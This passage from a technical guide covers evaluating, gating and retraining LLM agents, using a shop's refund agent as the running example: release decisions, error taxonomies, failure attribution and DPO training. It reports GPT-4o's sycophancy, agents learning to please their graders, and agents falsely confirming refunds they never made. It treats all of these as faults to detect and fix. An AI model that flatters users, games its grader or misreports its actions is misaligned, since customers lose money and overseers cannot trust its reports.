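OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* provide mixed evidence on whether it kept its other promises. The note on a June 2025 update to voice conversations lists known faults, including unintended sounds that resembled advertisements. The 2026 notes on updates to ChatGPT's fast "Instant" models list improvements but no known faults. An OpenAI research lead quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* said that one of these updates, in May 2026, also reduced sycophancy, but the official note mentioned only style and quality. The notes from May 2025 to August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase, although OpenAI could have run one without listing it.

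According to the notes, OpenAI also withdrew an update to o4-mini in June 2025, within a week of releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. In January 2026, it deliberately shortened two of the thinking settings for GPT-5.2 and accidentally shortened a third, which it restored only after 25 days.

OpenAI announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and promised there to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, but commercial pressure continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Flattery can also bring people back, so that goal rewards the behaviour that misled OpenAI in April.

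### Whether testers should hold a veto

Expert testers were right about GPT-4o, and only people can catch a problem that nobody has thought to measure. But a single launch doesn't show how often such warnings are wrong, so this case alone doesn't show whether testers should be able to stop a launch. Suppose 5 of 100 updates have a serious hidden fault, and the testers object to 4 of those and to 19 of the 95 good ones. Only 4 of their 23 objections, or 17%, would be correct, and a permanent veto would block 19 good updates to stop 4 bad ones.

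The other possible lesson is that OpenAI should have built the missing sycophancy test. This was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. A new test gives everyone the same evidence and can be reused on every later release, but it covers only the fault people already know about.

Tests can also stop being informative as models improve. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that most of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6's ability to work autonomously had become saturated. Expert judgement was therefore necessary to assess the model's risks, but Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, who were judging their employer's model.

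A temporary hold would combine the advantages of both approaches. If two testers object, the launch stops for five working days while the team turns their concern into a test. OpenAI, for example, could have collected a few hundred messages in which users proposed bad ideas, then counted how often the old and new versions praised those ideas. The launch stays blocked if the test confirms the problem; otherwise, the owner decides whether to release and records the reasons. The team also tracks which objections proved right, to learn how much weight to give future ones.

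### Updates that an agent writes for itself

Some agents can rewrite their own prompts, memory or workflows after learning from past sessions. An agent may propose many updates, and a few will look good by chance. It may also learn to produce answers that its grader likes. Lonkar proposes a gate for such updates:

1. Freeze the proposed version, so that the agent can't change it during the test.
2. Compare it with the incumbent on fresh cases that nobody used to develop it.
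3. Use a separate fresh sample to compare the grader with a more trusted method, such as a code check or human reviewers who don't know which version they are judging.
4. Accept the update only if the gain is large enough after allowing for both kinds of error.
5. Check that other important abilities have not fallen too far below those of a fixed older version.
6. Apply absolute rules, such as limits on permissions, that no score can outweigh.
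7. Run a canary with a named person who can stop it.

The fourth step uses this rule:

measured gain − sampling error − highest plausible grader bias ≥ required gain

If the evidence is inconclusive, the team keeps the current version. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version prevents the slow decline that can happen when each release is slightly worse than the last. The team can replace that older version with a newer one, but only after comparing the two directly and adding the permitted loss to a running total.

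The gate also becomes stricter with each candidate, because every additional candidate is another chance of a false acceptance. With three measures and an overall false-acceptance risk of 5%, each test of the first candidate has an error allowance of about 0.5% for sampling and the same for grader bias. For the hundredth candidate, each allowance is 10,000 times smaller.

Lonkar tested the idea only in simulations. In one, the grader overrated updates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the grader check, the gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten proposals. With the check, it accepted none. But when the sample used for the check understated the bias as 0.05, the gate accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series. The method depends on checking the grader with cases that resemble the real test.

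It also needs a lot of data. For the first candidate, the shop needs about 85,000 cases for each measure to be confident of accepting an update whose true gain exceeds the required minimum by 0.10. Roughly 68,000 of those are for checking the grader. If a person spent one minute on each, the work would take more than 1,100 hours. The shop could do this for refunds, where code can compare the result with payment records, but not for the clarity of its explanations. A team that can't collect that many cases can still freeze each candidate, test it on fresh cases and keep the incumbent when the results are unclear.

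### What outside reviewers can do

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

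METR (2026) had less independence when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier, in June. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

METR's right to publish does not let it stop a release. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. The point about authority is correct, although a critical public report could still make a bad release more damaging for the company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announces a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, Anthropic accepts that safety remains its own responsibility and says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

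In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Regulators can have stronger powers in particular industries. Zhou notes that in fields such as health care, a large enough change in an AI feature's behaviour may require a new assessment or notifying the regulator.

### A decision on the refund agent

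Three days into the shop's two-week A/B test, each version has handled 30,000 sessions. The candidate has completed 91% of its sessions and the current version 90%. The 95% interval for the gain, adjusted for repeat customers, is 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. The sales team wants the candidate live before a big sale at the weekend.

The candidate has sent 22 refunds to the wrong account and the incumbent has sent 15, a rise of 0.023 points (interval −0.016 to +0.063). The shop's guardrail allows a rise of at most 0.05 points, and the interval extends above that limit, so the candidate has not passed.

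A full release would complete about 200 more sessions a day, but the change in wrong refunds could be anywhere from 3 fewer a day to 13 more. If each extra completed session saves $4 of staff time and each wrong refund costs $80 to repair, the release would save $800 a day. The best estimate of the added cost is about $370 a day, but it could be as high as $1,000. On average the release looks profitable. However, the customers who lose their refunds are not the ones who benefit, which is why the shop set a limit on wrong refunds instead of trading them against savings.

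Raising the guardrail from 0.05 to 0.07 points now so that the candidate passes would make the guardrail meaningless, because the team could do the same after any disappointing result. If 0.05 was a poor choice, the shop can change it for the next candidate and record why.

Finishing the test would take 11 more days and cost about $4,400 in delayed savings from the half of customers who don't yet have the candidate. If the error rates stayed the same, the candidate would end with about 103 wrong refunds and the incumbent with 70. The interval would then run from 0.005 to 0.042 points. The candidate would pass the guardrail, but it would almost certainly be worse than the incumbent at sending refunds to the right person. The shop had already decided that a clear rise in wrong refunds should block the release, so waiting alone probably won't lead to approval.

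A better option is the block suggested earlier, in which the payment code allows refunds only to the account that paid for the order. Adding it creates a new candidate, which needs another regression run and a new canary. The shop must also measure the completion rate again, because customers who have closed their old accounts will now need help from staff. The owner might record the decision like this.

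| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Refused for full release |
| Reason | The test has not ruled out a rise of more than 0.05 points in wrong refunds |
| Known gap | No results yet for customers who return within seven days |
| Condition for another review | The payment code blocks other accounts, and the new candidate passes its tests and canary |
| Owner | Head of payments |
| Expiry | The evidence lapses after 90 days, or earlier if the model, prompt or tools change |

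The shop can run the sale with the version of the agent it already has. If it plans every deadline around that version, rejecting a candidate delays an improvement but doesn't put the sale at risk, and the owner will find it easier to reject one.

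## Collecting production errors and sorting them into a taxonomy

After rejecting the candidate, the shop still runs an agent that fails in 2,000 sessions a day. Nobody can read them all, so the team reads a sample and sorts the failures into an error taxonomy, a defined set of categories for labelling and counting traces. The counts help the team decide what to fix first.

### Random and targeted samples

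In a random sample, every session has the same chance of selection, so the team can estimate how common each error is. A targeted sample contains sessions that look suspicious, so reviewers find more errors per hour of reading.

| How the shop picks traces | Main blind spot |
|---|---|
| At random | A small batch may contain no rare errors |
| Complaints | Customers don't report every problem |
| Staff takeovers | The agent may not hand over a case that it wrongly thinks it has solved |
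| Retries by the customer or the agent | Some errors go through at the first attempt |
| Grader flags | A grader mostly finds the kinds of failure it already knows |

*AI Evals* recommends keeping some random traces in every batch to catch failures that the other signals miss. A random sample of 400 sessions would estimate the shop's 10% failure rate to within about 3 percentage points. The sample would rarely include a refund to the wrong account, but the nightly check against payment records can find those refunds.

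The random sample should include sessions that look successful. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 2,790 runs of research agents and found errors in 36.9% of the successful ones.

Pooling the two kinds of sample gives a false rate. Suppose the shop's signals pick out 3,000 of a day's 20,000 sessions. The team reads 200 of these, chosen at random, and finds that the agent misstated the refund policy in 40. It also reads 200 of the other 17,000 and finds 2 such errors. Pooling them gives 42 errors in 400 sessions, or 10.5%. But suspicious sessions are half of what the team read and only 15% of the traffic. Weighting each group by its real size gives:

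(3,000 × 40/200 + 17,000 × 2/200) / 20,000 = (600 + 170) / 20,000 = 3.85%

The weighting works only because the team sampled at random within each group and knows the size of both groups. If reviewers pick whichever complaints look interesting, they may find new errors in those traces but can't use them to estimate an error rate.

### What complaints miss

In this example, 170 of the 770 daily errors (22%) happen in sessions that raised no signal. The 170 is a rough estimate because it is based on 2 errors in 200 sessions, which is compatible with anything from about 50 to 600 errors a day.

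Customers can't complain about an error they don't notice. Someone who is wrongly told that the 30-day limit has passed may accept it, and someone who receives too much money has little reason to write in. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way may not check for weeks whether it arrived. The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, so a new "report a problem" button could double complaints even if the agent hasn't changed.

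Complaints are more useful for diagnosis, because they often name the wrong amount or the missing action. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the complaint and works back through the trace. On traces from a telecoms agent, the method found 32.5% more of the true causes than the best alternative, but its F1 score, which also penalises false leads, was only 9.6% higher.

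### From notes to categories

1. Read traces and take notes. For each failed session, somebody who knows the refund business writes down the first thing that went wrong and that the agent did not later put right. Later mistakes are often consequences, and they can look worse than the original. In a run examined by Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, one wrong click opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent many later steps on failed attempts to recover.
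2. Group the notes. Notes belong together if the same change would probably fix them.
3. Define each category. Write one rule for what belongs, one for what doesn't, and an example of each.
4. Label independently. Two people label the same traces without seeing each other's choices.
5. Measure agreement and discuss every trace on which they differ.
6. Revise the rules and test them on fresh traces, because the labellers will remember the old ones.
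7. Freeze a numbered version and store that number with every label.
8. Keep an "unknown" class and read it regularly. If it grows, the agent may have started to fail in a new way.

*AI Evals* advises against writing detailed criteria before reading traces, because reviewers then look only for what is on the list. Their idea of a good answer also changes as they read. A person should annotate at least 30 traces before a model suggests any errors, since the model's guesses can bias that person's judgment. Reviewers should also record faults unrelated to the model, such as a missing tracking link.

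The guide's rule is to read traces until no new kinds of failure appear, which usually takes at least 100 traces. A kind that makes up 3% of failures has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100 randomly chosen failed sessions, but refunds to the wrong account, which make up 10 in 2,000 failures, have a 39% chance.

*AI Evals* also suggests starting with one expert who decides what counts as good. This is quick and avoids long arguments, but it can't show whether anyone else can apply the definitions. The shop needs a second labeller before it hands the labelling to other staff or to an LLM judge.

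### Ten refund traces

Suppose two people at the shop have drafted four categories and an "unknown" class, and each labels ten failed sessions.

| Trace | First thing that went wrong | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A misspelt name brought up a stranger's order, and the agent refunded the stranger | Wrong order | Wrong order |
| 2 | The customer swapped two digits; the agent opened another order, which was too old, and refused | Wrong order | Policy misapplied |
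| 3 | The payment tool timed out, and the agent confirmed the refund | False confirmation | False confirmation |
| 4 | The payment was waiting for review, and the agent said it had gone through | False confirmation | False confirmation |
| 5 | The agent promised a refund without calling the payment tool | False confirmation | False confirmation |
| 6 | The agent refused a request made on day 29 | Policy misapplied | Policy misapplied |
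| 7 | The customer pleaded, and the agent paid on day 34 | Policy misapplied | Policy misapplied |
| 8 | The customer returned two items; the agent refunded one and wrote "all done" | Message overlooked | False confirmation |
| 9 | The agent asked three times for an order number it already had | Message overlooked | Unknown |
| 10 | The reply stopped in mid-sentence, with no error in the log | Unknown | Unknown |

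They agree on seven of the ten. Some of that would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account. The first person used "false confirmation" for 3 traces in 10 and the second for 4 in 10, so two people labelling at random with those habits would both choose it 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. Adding the same product for the other labels gives 22%:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.62

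With only ten traces, the margin of error is about 0.36 either way, so the shop should repeat the exercise with 100 or more. The three disagreements already help to clarify the labels, though. In trace 2, the second person labelled the visible result, a refusal, but the agent had already gone wrong by opening the wrong order. "Policy misapplied" therefore now applies only when the agent had the right order. In trace 8, the agent overlooked an item and then falsely said "all done", so the earlier error decides the label. For trace 9, the labellers widen "message overlooked" to cover details as well as requests.

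### Symptom, cause and severity

A label such as "wrong refusal" describes what the customer experienced, which is a poor guide to what needs fixing. Traces 2 and 6 both ended in a wrong refusal, but the first needs a better order check and the second a better reading of the policy. Traces 1 and 2 both began with the wrong order, but the first ended with money sent to a stranger and the second with an annoying delay. The shop should therefore record the symptom, cause and severity in separate fields and base its categories on the cause.

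| Category | What belongs | Owner | Likely fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong order | The agent acts on an order that isn't the customer's | Order-system team | Compare the customer's details with the order before any decision |
| False confirmation | The agent reports an action that the records contradict | Harness team | Let code write the confirmation from the payment record |
| Policy misapplied | Right order, wrong decision | Refund manager | Check the 30-day limit in code |
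| Message overlooked | The agent ignores a request or detail in the conversation | Model team | Add training examples |
| Unknown | No other rule fits | Whoever leads the weekly review | Read again each month |

At this stage, reviewers record only the causes they can see in the trace. *AI Evals* advises investigating why an error happened only after the team has decided which errors to fix, so that reviewers can read more sessions. The owner then finds out, for instance, whether the lookup ignored a misspelt field or the agent ignored a warning.

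### Ranking the categories

A simple ranking multiplies how often an error happens by what it costs.

| Category | Sessions a day | Average cost | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message overlooked | 900 | $4 | $3,600 |
| Policy misapplied | 250 | $10 | $2,500 |
| False confirmation | 120 | $15 | $1,800 |
| Wrong order | 200 | $7.80 | $1,560 |

"Wrong order" ranks last, although it is the category that includes refunds sent to the wrong people. Its average combines 10 of these refunds at $80 each with 190 delays at $4 each. The shop should list the misdirected refunds separately and review every one, however few there are.

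*AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a similar exception in a system built at Disney, which uses language models to diagnose why software on two streaming platforms recommends the wrong films and shows. The system calculates a problem's "severity" from the share of bad sessions it affects, so it rated age-inappropriate suggestions "medium" on one platform and "low" on the other, where they made up 1.8% of bad sessions. A 5% cut-off would have dropped them there, so the system keeps safety-related categories whatever their size.

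The ranking also gives a score of zero to any error that nobody has seen yet. By the rule of three, an error that never appears in a random sample of 400 sessions could still occur up to 150 times a day, so the shop should add serious harms its red team has found to the list.

A frequent error may also have little to do with failure. In the research-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the most common error was a gap in the evidence, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with some rarer errors, such as a skipped check. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared failed and successful debates between agents. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. These comparisons are a good reason to label some successful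 sessions before choosing what to fix, though they don't prove what caused the failures.

Finally, the table doesn't show how much work each repair takes. A check that compares a customer's name with the order might take a day to build, while training a model to overlook fewer details could take months.

### Published taxonomies and home-grown ones

A team can also start from an existing taxonomy. MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, contains 14 kinds of failure and draws on more than 1,600 traces, according to Huo and colleagues. It sorts the failures into three broad groups: system design faults, misalignment between agents and weak verification. TRAIL labels the location and type of each error in 148 long traces from research and coding tasks.

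A team can use a published list from the first day, compare its results with other people's, and check for failures it has not yet met. But the list's categories have to fit many products. The shop has only one agent, so MAST's group for misalignment between agents would stay empty. "Wrong order" and "false confirmation" could both be filed under weak verification, although different teams have to fix them.

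*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends deriving the first taxonomy from traces of the team's own system, so the categories match that system's tools and owners. This takes a lot of work, especially at research scale. The seven experts who labelled Wang and colleagues' runs each spent more than 300 hours on them. A taxonomy built this way also leaves out any kind of failure that didn't appear in the sampled traces.

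Pitre and colleagues combined the approaches by fixing six broad groups in advance, filling in detailed categories from 3,211 failed debates, and looking for new categories among the notes that fitted no existing one. To test the taxonomy, they asked people who had not yet seen it to describe what went wrong in 200 failed debates. Of the errors described, 93.4% fitted a detailed category. When annotators then used the taxonomy, their labels overlapped by 0.82 for the broad groups and 0.73 for the detailed categories, where 1 means identical sets of labels.

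The shop can test MAST the same way on its first 100 notes. If many notes fit no category, or most fall into one, the shop should build its own list of categories and record the nearest MAST group beside each, so that it can compare its results with those of others.

### Finding the decisive error

Even experts often disagree about where a run went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) presents a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Three people with experience of debugging such systems labelled the runs. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement, on the same scale as kappa, was 0.72 on which agent or component was responsible and 0.64 on which step. The paper does not report how many runs more than one person labelled, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge.

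Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. *AgentRx* (2026) re-examines a run in which an agent could not open some documents at step 3. An earlier benchmark listed that step as the cause of the failure, but the agent recovered from it and failed later for another reason. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure became inevitable. If the shop's agent opened the wrong order at step 3 and a check at step 6 should have caught the mistake, they would blame step 6. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, which in this example is step 3. Either definition can be useful, but the shop must write one into its rules.

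*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) first tested whether language models could identify the agent and the step that caused a failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Models have since improved a great deal on it.

| Test and method | Origin of the errors | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | Natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
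| Who&When, Deng and colleagues, October 2026 | Natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark, their best method | Natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues | Inserted by researchers | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The high scores in the last row don't carry over to natural failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small, fast program to pick the decisive step. It was right for 90.9% of the inserted errors but only 27.1% of the natural ones in Chen and colleagues' benchmark. It was trained on far fewer natural failures, which probably explains part of the gap.

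Chen and colleagues' 33.3% comes mostly from an older model, GPT-4o, which was also given the correct answer to each task. Without the answer, which a company rarely has for live sessions, the figure fell to 27.6%.

A newer model doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to find the step that caused the failure in Who&When runs. The models found it in 43–52% of short runs and 25–39% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so small differences between the models mean little.

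Length makes the task harder because a model may settle on a plausible error before it has read everything. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on TRAIL, whose typical trace is about 100,000 tokens (word pieces) long. Even after each model was repeatedly told to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not read, the joint scores for place and kind of error were only 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of 50 even longer records, the same instruction raised Opus 4.8's F1 from 0.47 to 0.61. On short traces it often made the results worse, because the model had nothing left to read and changed correct answers when challenged.

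Better records help more reliably. When Chen and colleagues gave a model only what each agent had written, it found the right step in 17% of runs. When they added the instructions and messages each agent had received, and a description of the system, it found the right step in 30%. The shop should therefore store everything each agent received at each step, as well as the agent's replies.

For now, a model is most useful for shortlisting the steps that may have caused a failure. On 126 natural failures, the top three steps that Duan and colleagues' program chose included the right one 78% of the time, compared with 35% for random choices. A reviewer can check three steps quickly, but should read the whole trace if none of them explains the failure.

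### Closing the list of categories

Once the team has good definitions, a model can label far more sessions than people can. Judging 96,801 sessions on one of Disney's platforms cost an estimated $321. But Kim and colleagues found that the model needed a fixed list of categories. When it could name them freely, it produced more than 30 overlapping categories on one platform. Rules about format and merging reduced these to 22. Kim's team then defined 13 categories and instructed the model not to add others. It still used 16 labels, but cleaning them up took a single renaming.

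A closed list can also hide problems. When somebody wiped the other platform's category database, the strict instruction remained, and the model put every session into one of two categories until the team restored the list. Kim and colleagues' quality checks treat catch-all categories as a fault. That makes sense if the model uses them for difficult cases, but without an "unknown" category it has to force new errors into old ones. The shop can close the list for counting, keep "unknown" on it, and have a person read the errors filed there.

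The model also rated some problems as more severe than they were. Severity depended on the number of sessions affected, which the prompt did not include, so the model guessed. Supplying the counts and percentages solved this on both platforms. In an early run, the model also cited as evidence 904 session identifiers that didn't exist, and code now removes any such identifiers.

Even when an error category is well supported, the proposed fix can be wrong. On one platform, the most common problem was a mismatch between users' tastes and the suggested genres. The system proposed two plausible changes to the software, but neither improved the recommendations in offline tests. The "likely fix" in the shop's table is therefore a guess and has to go through the same tests as any other candidate.

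### When the labels change and the agent doesn't

An error count can rise because the agent got worse, or because the team changed its definition of an error, its grader or how it selects traces. Kim and colleagues' judge rejected 19.5% of sessions on one platform and 4.1% on the other. They warn against treating the gap as a difference in quality, because each platform had its own judge prompt and the team had revised one of them partway through.

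Suppose the shop finds false confirmations in 30 of 1,000 random sessions in April, or 3.0%. In May it widens the category to include promises about when the money will arrive, and finds them in 50 of 1,000, or 5.0%. Most of the increase comes from the new definition. When the team relabels the April sessions with it, the count rises from 30 to 48, which accounts for 1.8 of the 2 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the rest.

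The team has to relabel the sessions that passed as well as the failures, since a wider definition mostly adds cases that had passed. If 1,000 sessions are too many to relabel, a random 200 will give a rougher answer. Switching to a new judge model requires the same relabeling, in addition to the usual correction for the judge's errors.

Labellers' standards shift too, even when the written rules stay the same. To detect this, the shop can mix 20 old traces into each month's batch without telling the labellers which they are, and compare the new labels with the old ones. The shop deletes its traces on a fixed date, so it needs to keep a small anonymised set for this check.

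## Turning labelled errors into training examples

Training should usually be the last repair a team tries. It takes longer than editing a prompt, and it can damage abilities unrelated to the error. It also can't correct a fault outside the model. If the refund policy in the shop's database is out of date, a retrained model will apply the outdated policy more consistently.

### Choosing the repair

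| Cause of the error | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| A tool returns wrong or incomplete data | Fix the tool, or make it reject unclear requests |
| A document is out of date or lacks the answer | Correct the document |
| The instructions are missing or ambiguous | Change the prompt |
| The agent can take an action it should never take | Remove the permission |
| The agent has good data and clear instructions but keeps choosing wrongly | Train the model |

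The prompt can affect a model's results more than expected. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that retrains small models. On a test of summarising dialogues, the system's biggest gain came from replacing "summarize this dialogue" with a prompt that specified the length, content and style. In another run, accuracy fell to 11% because the evaluation had left out the required system prompt, a problem that more training examples would not have solved.

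The shop can fix most of its error categories in code, for example by checking the 30-day limit. The exception is "message overlooked", which affects 900 sessions a day. Suppose the shop has already prompted the agent to address every item the customer mentions, but the error rate has barely changed. The model is then the likely cause, and the error is common enough to justify training.

### From one trace to three kinds of example

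A customer writes that she has returned a kettle and a toaster and wants a refund for both. The agent looks up the order, confirms that the kettle qualifies, refunds $40 for it and writes "All done". It never checks the toaster, which cost $25 and also qualifies.

The first three steps were correct, so the correction belongs at the fourth.

| Example | Starting point | What the shop adds |
|---|---|---|
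| Corrected demonstration | The session up to the kettle refund | The right remaining steps: check the toaster, refund $25, confirm both payments |
| Preference pair | The same | Better next step: check the toaster. Worse next step: write "All done" |
| Regression test | The customer's message and a copy of the original order record | A rule that the run passes only if it makes both refunds, to the right account, and changes nothing else |

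Developers should run the demonstration in the test environment before training on it, because an invented tool result could train the model to rely on data that the real tool never returns.

The shop shouldn't use this trace for both training and testing, because a model trained on the kettle and toaster may pass the test from memory. With 900 similar sessions a day, the shop can take its training examples from some customers and its tests from others.

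### Learning from demonstrations

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to make the demonstrated actions more probable. Training reduces this loss:

loss = −[ln π(a₁ | s₁) + ln π(a₂ | s₂) + … + ln π(a_T | s_T)]

s_t is everything the model has received by step t, a_t is the demonstrated action, and π is the probability the model assigns to that action. The toaster check adds 1.61 to the loss if the model assigns it a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if the probability is 0.8. The sum should cover only the agent's own words and tool calls, since the agent doesn't need to learn to write the customer's messages or the tools' replies.

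Fine-tuning works well when someone can write down the right action. It doesn't use the wrong action, so it only indirectly lowers the probability of a wrong response such as "All done".

### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair can train a reward model, which gives each response a score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers response A to response B:

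P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability of being preferred. Training adjusts the scores to make the responses people chose more likely to win. Adding 5 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a high score indicates only that a response is probably better than others the model has scored, not that the agent paid the refund.

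The team can then use the reward model to steer further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the agent on the pairs. It compares the model in training, π, with a fixed copy from before training, π_ref:

margin = β × [ln(π(better) / π_ref(better)) − ln(π(worse) / π_ref(worse))]

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−margin))

The loss falls when the better action becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The setting β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With a smaller β, the model has to move further from that starting point to reduce the loss by the same amount.

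The table shows the loss for the toaster pair with β = 0.5.

| | Probability of checking the toaster | Probability of "All done" | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 |
| A good result | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| A bad result | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.34 |

The bad result has the lowest loss, although the agent is half as likely to check the toaster as it was before training. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the two actions relative to each other, so training can make a third action more likely, such as passing every customer to staff. The team should therefore track the probability of the better action as well as the loss, and run the new model on whole tasks.

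### Where to put the correction in a long trace

Pairing a whole failed run with a whole successful one is simpler, but it also penalises the correct steps in the failed run. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which the first nine turns were right and the tenth was wrong, so training against all ten would discourage nine good decisions.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, place the correction at a step where a different action turns failure into success. They started from failed runs by an agent with 8 billion parameters, or weights:

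1. A stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggested five alternative actions at each step.
2. The same stronger model scored the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step became a candidate if the original scored low and at least one alternative scored high.
3. The researchers swapped in the high-scoring alternative and let the original agent finish the task.
4. If the agent succeeded, they kept the alternative and the original action as a preference pair.

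They tested several training methods on 103 research questions.

| Training method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original fine-tuning | 35.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own successful runs | 34.9% |
| DPO on pairs of whole runs | 38.9% |
| DPO on every step, using the stronger model's scores | 38.9% |
| DPO on selected steps, without running the task to check them | 43.6% |
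| DPO on selected and checked steps | 49.5% |

The check cut the training set from 4,126 pairs to 671 and improved the results. The worse action in each pair also needed to be the agent's own mistake. Pairing the stronger model's successes with that model's own failures gave 46.6%.

With only 103 questions, a gap of 5 or 6 points is about six answers, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain. An alternative action can also pass the check by luck. If an agent would recover from a given step 30% of the time whatever it did there, there would be an 83% chance of at least one success in five tries. The shop should therefore run both the original action and the alternative several times, and keep the pair only if the alternative succeeds clearly more often.

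The alternative shouldn't contain the answer to the whole task either, or almost any step will look decisive. *AgenTracer* (2025) uses similar swaps to find the causes of failures, and instructs the model proposing corrections to fix the local error without revealing the full solution.

When a correction at any of several steps could have saved the run, the earliest step is usually the best place for it. Errors tend to cluster, and *The Cost of Failure* (2026) links failed actions in an agent's history to lower success afterwards. An early correction also saves the customer from the later mistakes.

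### NVIDIA's employee assistant

Companies use the term "data flywheel" for a repeating cycle of collecting errors, retraining and releasing. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the chip company NVIDIA. The company's internal assistant is available to more than 30,000 employees and has about 800 users a week. A model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts of the system, and another model rephrases the question for the document search.

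Over three months, users gave 729 positive and 495 negative ratings. The team attributed 26 of the negative ratings (5.25%) to routing errors and estimated that rephrasing errors caused another 3.2%. It calls these the two main kinds of failure, but fixing both completely would have resolved only about 8.5% of the negative ratings.

An LLM judge flagged 140 routing decisions as wrong, but only 32 were. The other 108 flags (77%) were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues mistakenly report this 77% as the rate at which the judge detected routing errors. The counts don't show how many real errors it missed. People had to check the flags, as the shop's reviewers do, before the team could train on them.

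The team then fine-tuned a router with 8 billion parameters to replace one with 70 billion. Both scored 96%. The smaller model had scored 14% without adaptation and 86% with "prompt-tuning", a term the paper doesn't define.

The 96% score is weak evidence that the new router improved on the old one. Before the team removed duplicates, the data for training and testing consisted of 729 original examples and the 32 corrections. Since 729 is also the number of positive ratings, the original examples were probably questions that the old router had handled well. If so, the old router would score about 96% (729 of 761), and so would a new router that copied all its decisions, including the 32 mistakes. The paper shows one corrected routing error but doesn't report separate results for the 32 corrections.

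The result is still good evidence that a much smaller model can do a narrow job about as well as a large one. Routing time fell from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds, although users would hardly notice this in an answer that takes about 12 seconds.

The evidence on rephrasing is weaker. The team read 250 of the negative ratings, found 10 bad rephrasings and chose 4 as examples. A larger model used these to generate about 5,000 synthetic questions and rephrasings. The team used 80% of them for training, 10% for adjusting the settings and 10% for the final test. The old model scored 73.8% and the fine-tuned one 77.5%.

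That 3.7-point gain shows that the new model is better at imitating the synthetic examples. It doesn't show that employees found more of the documents they needed, because the test came from the same generator as the training data. With about 500 test questions, the gain could also be partly due to chance. A better test would have used real questions that employees asked after the training data ended.

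In one of the rephrasing errors, the assistant expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". A list of company abbreviations might have corrected this without training. Shukla and colleagues recommend canary releases and rollbacks but report no comparison of user ratings before and after the new models went live.

### Airbnb's support staff

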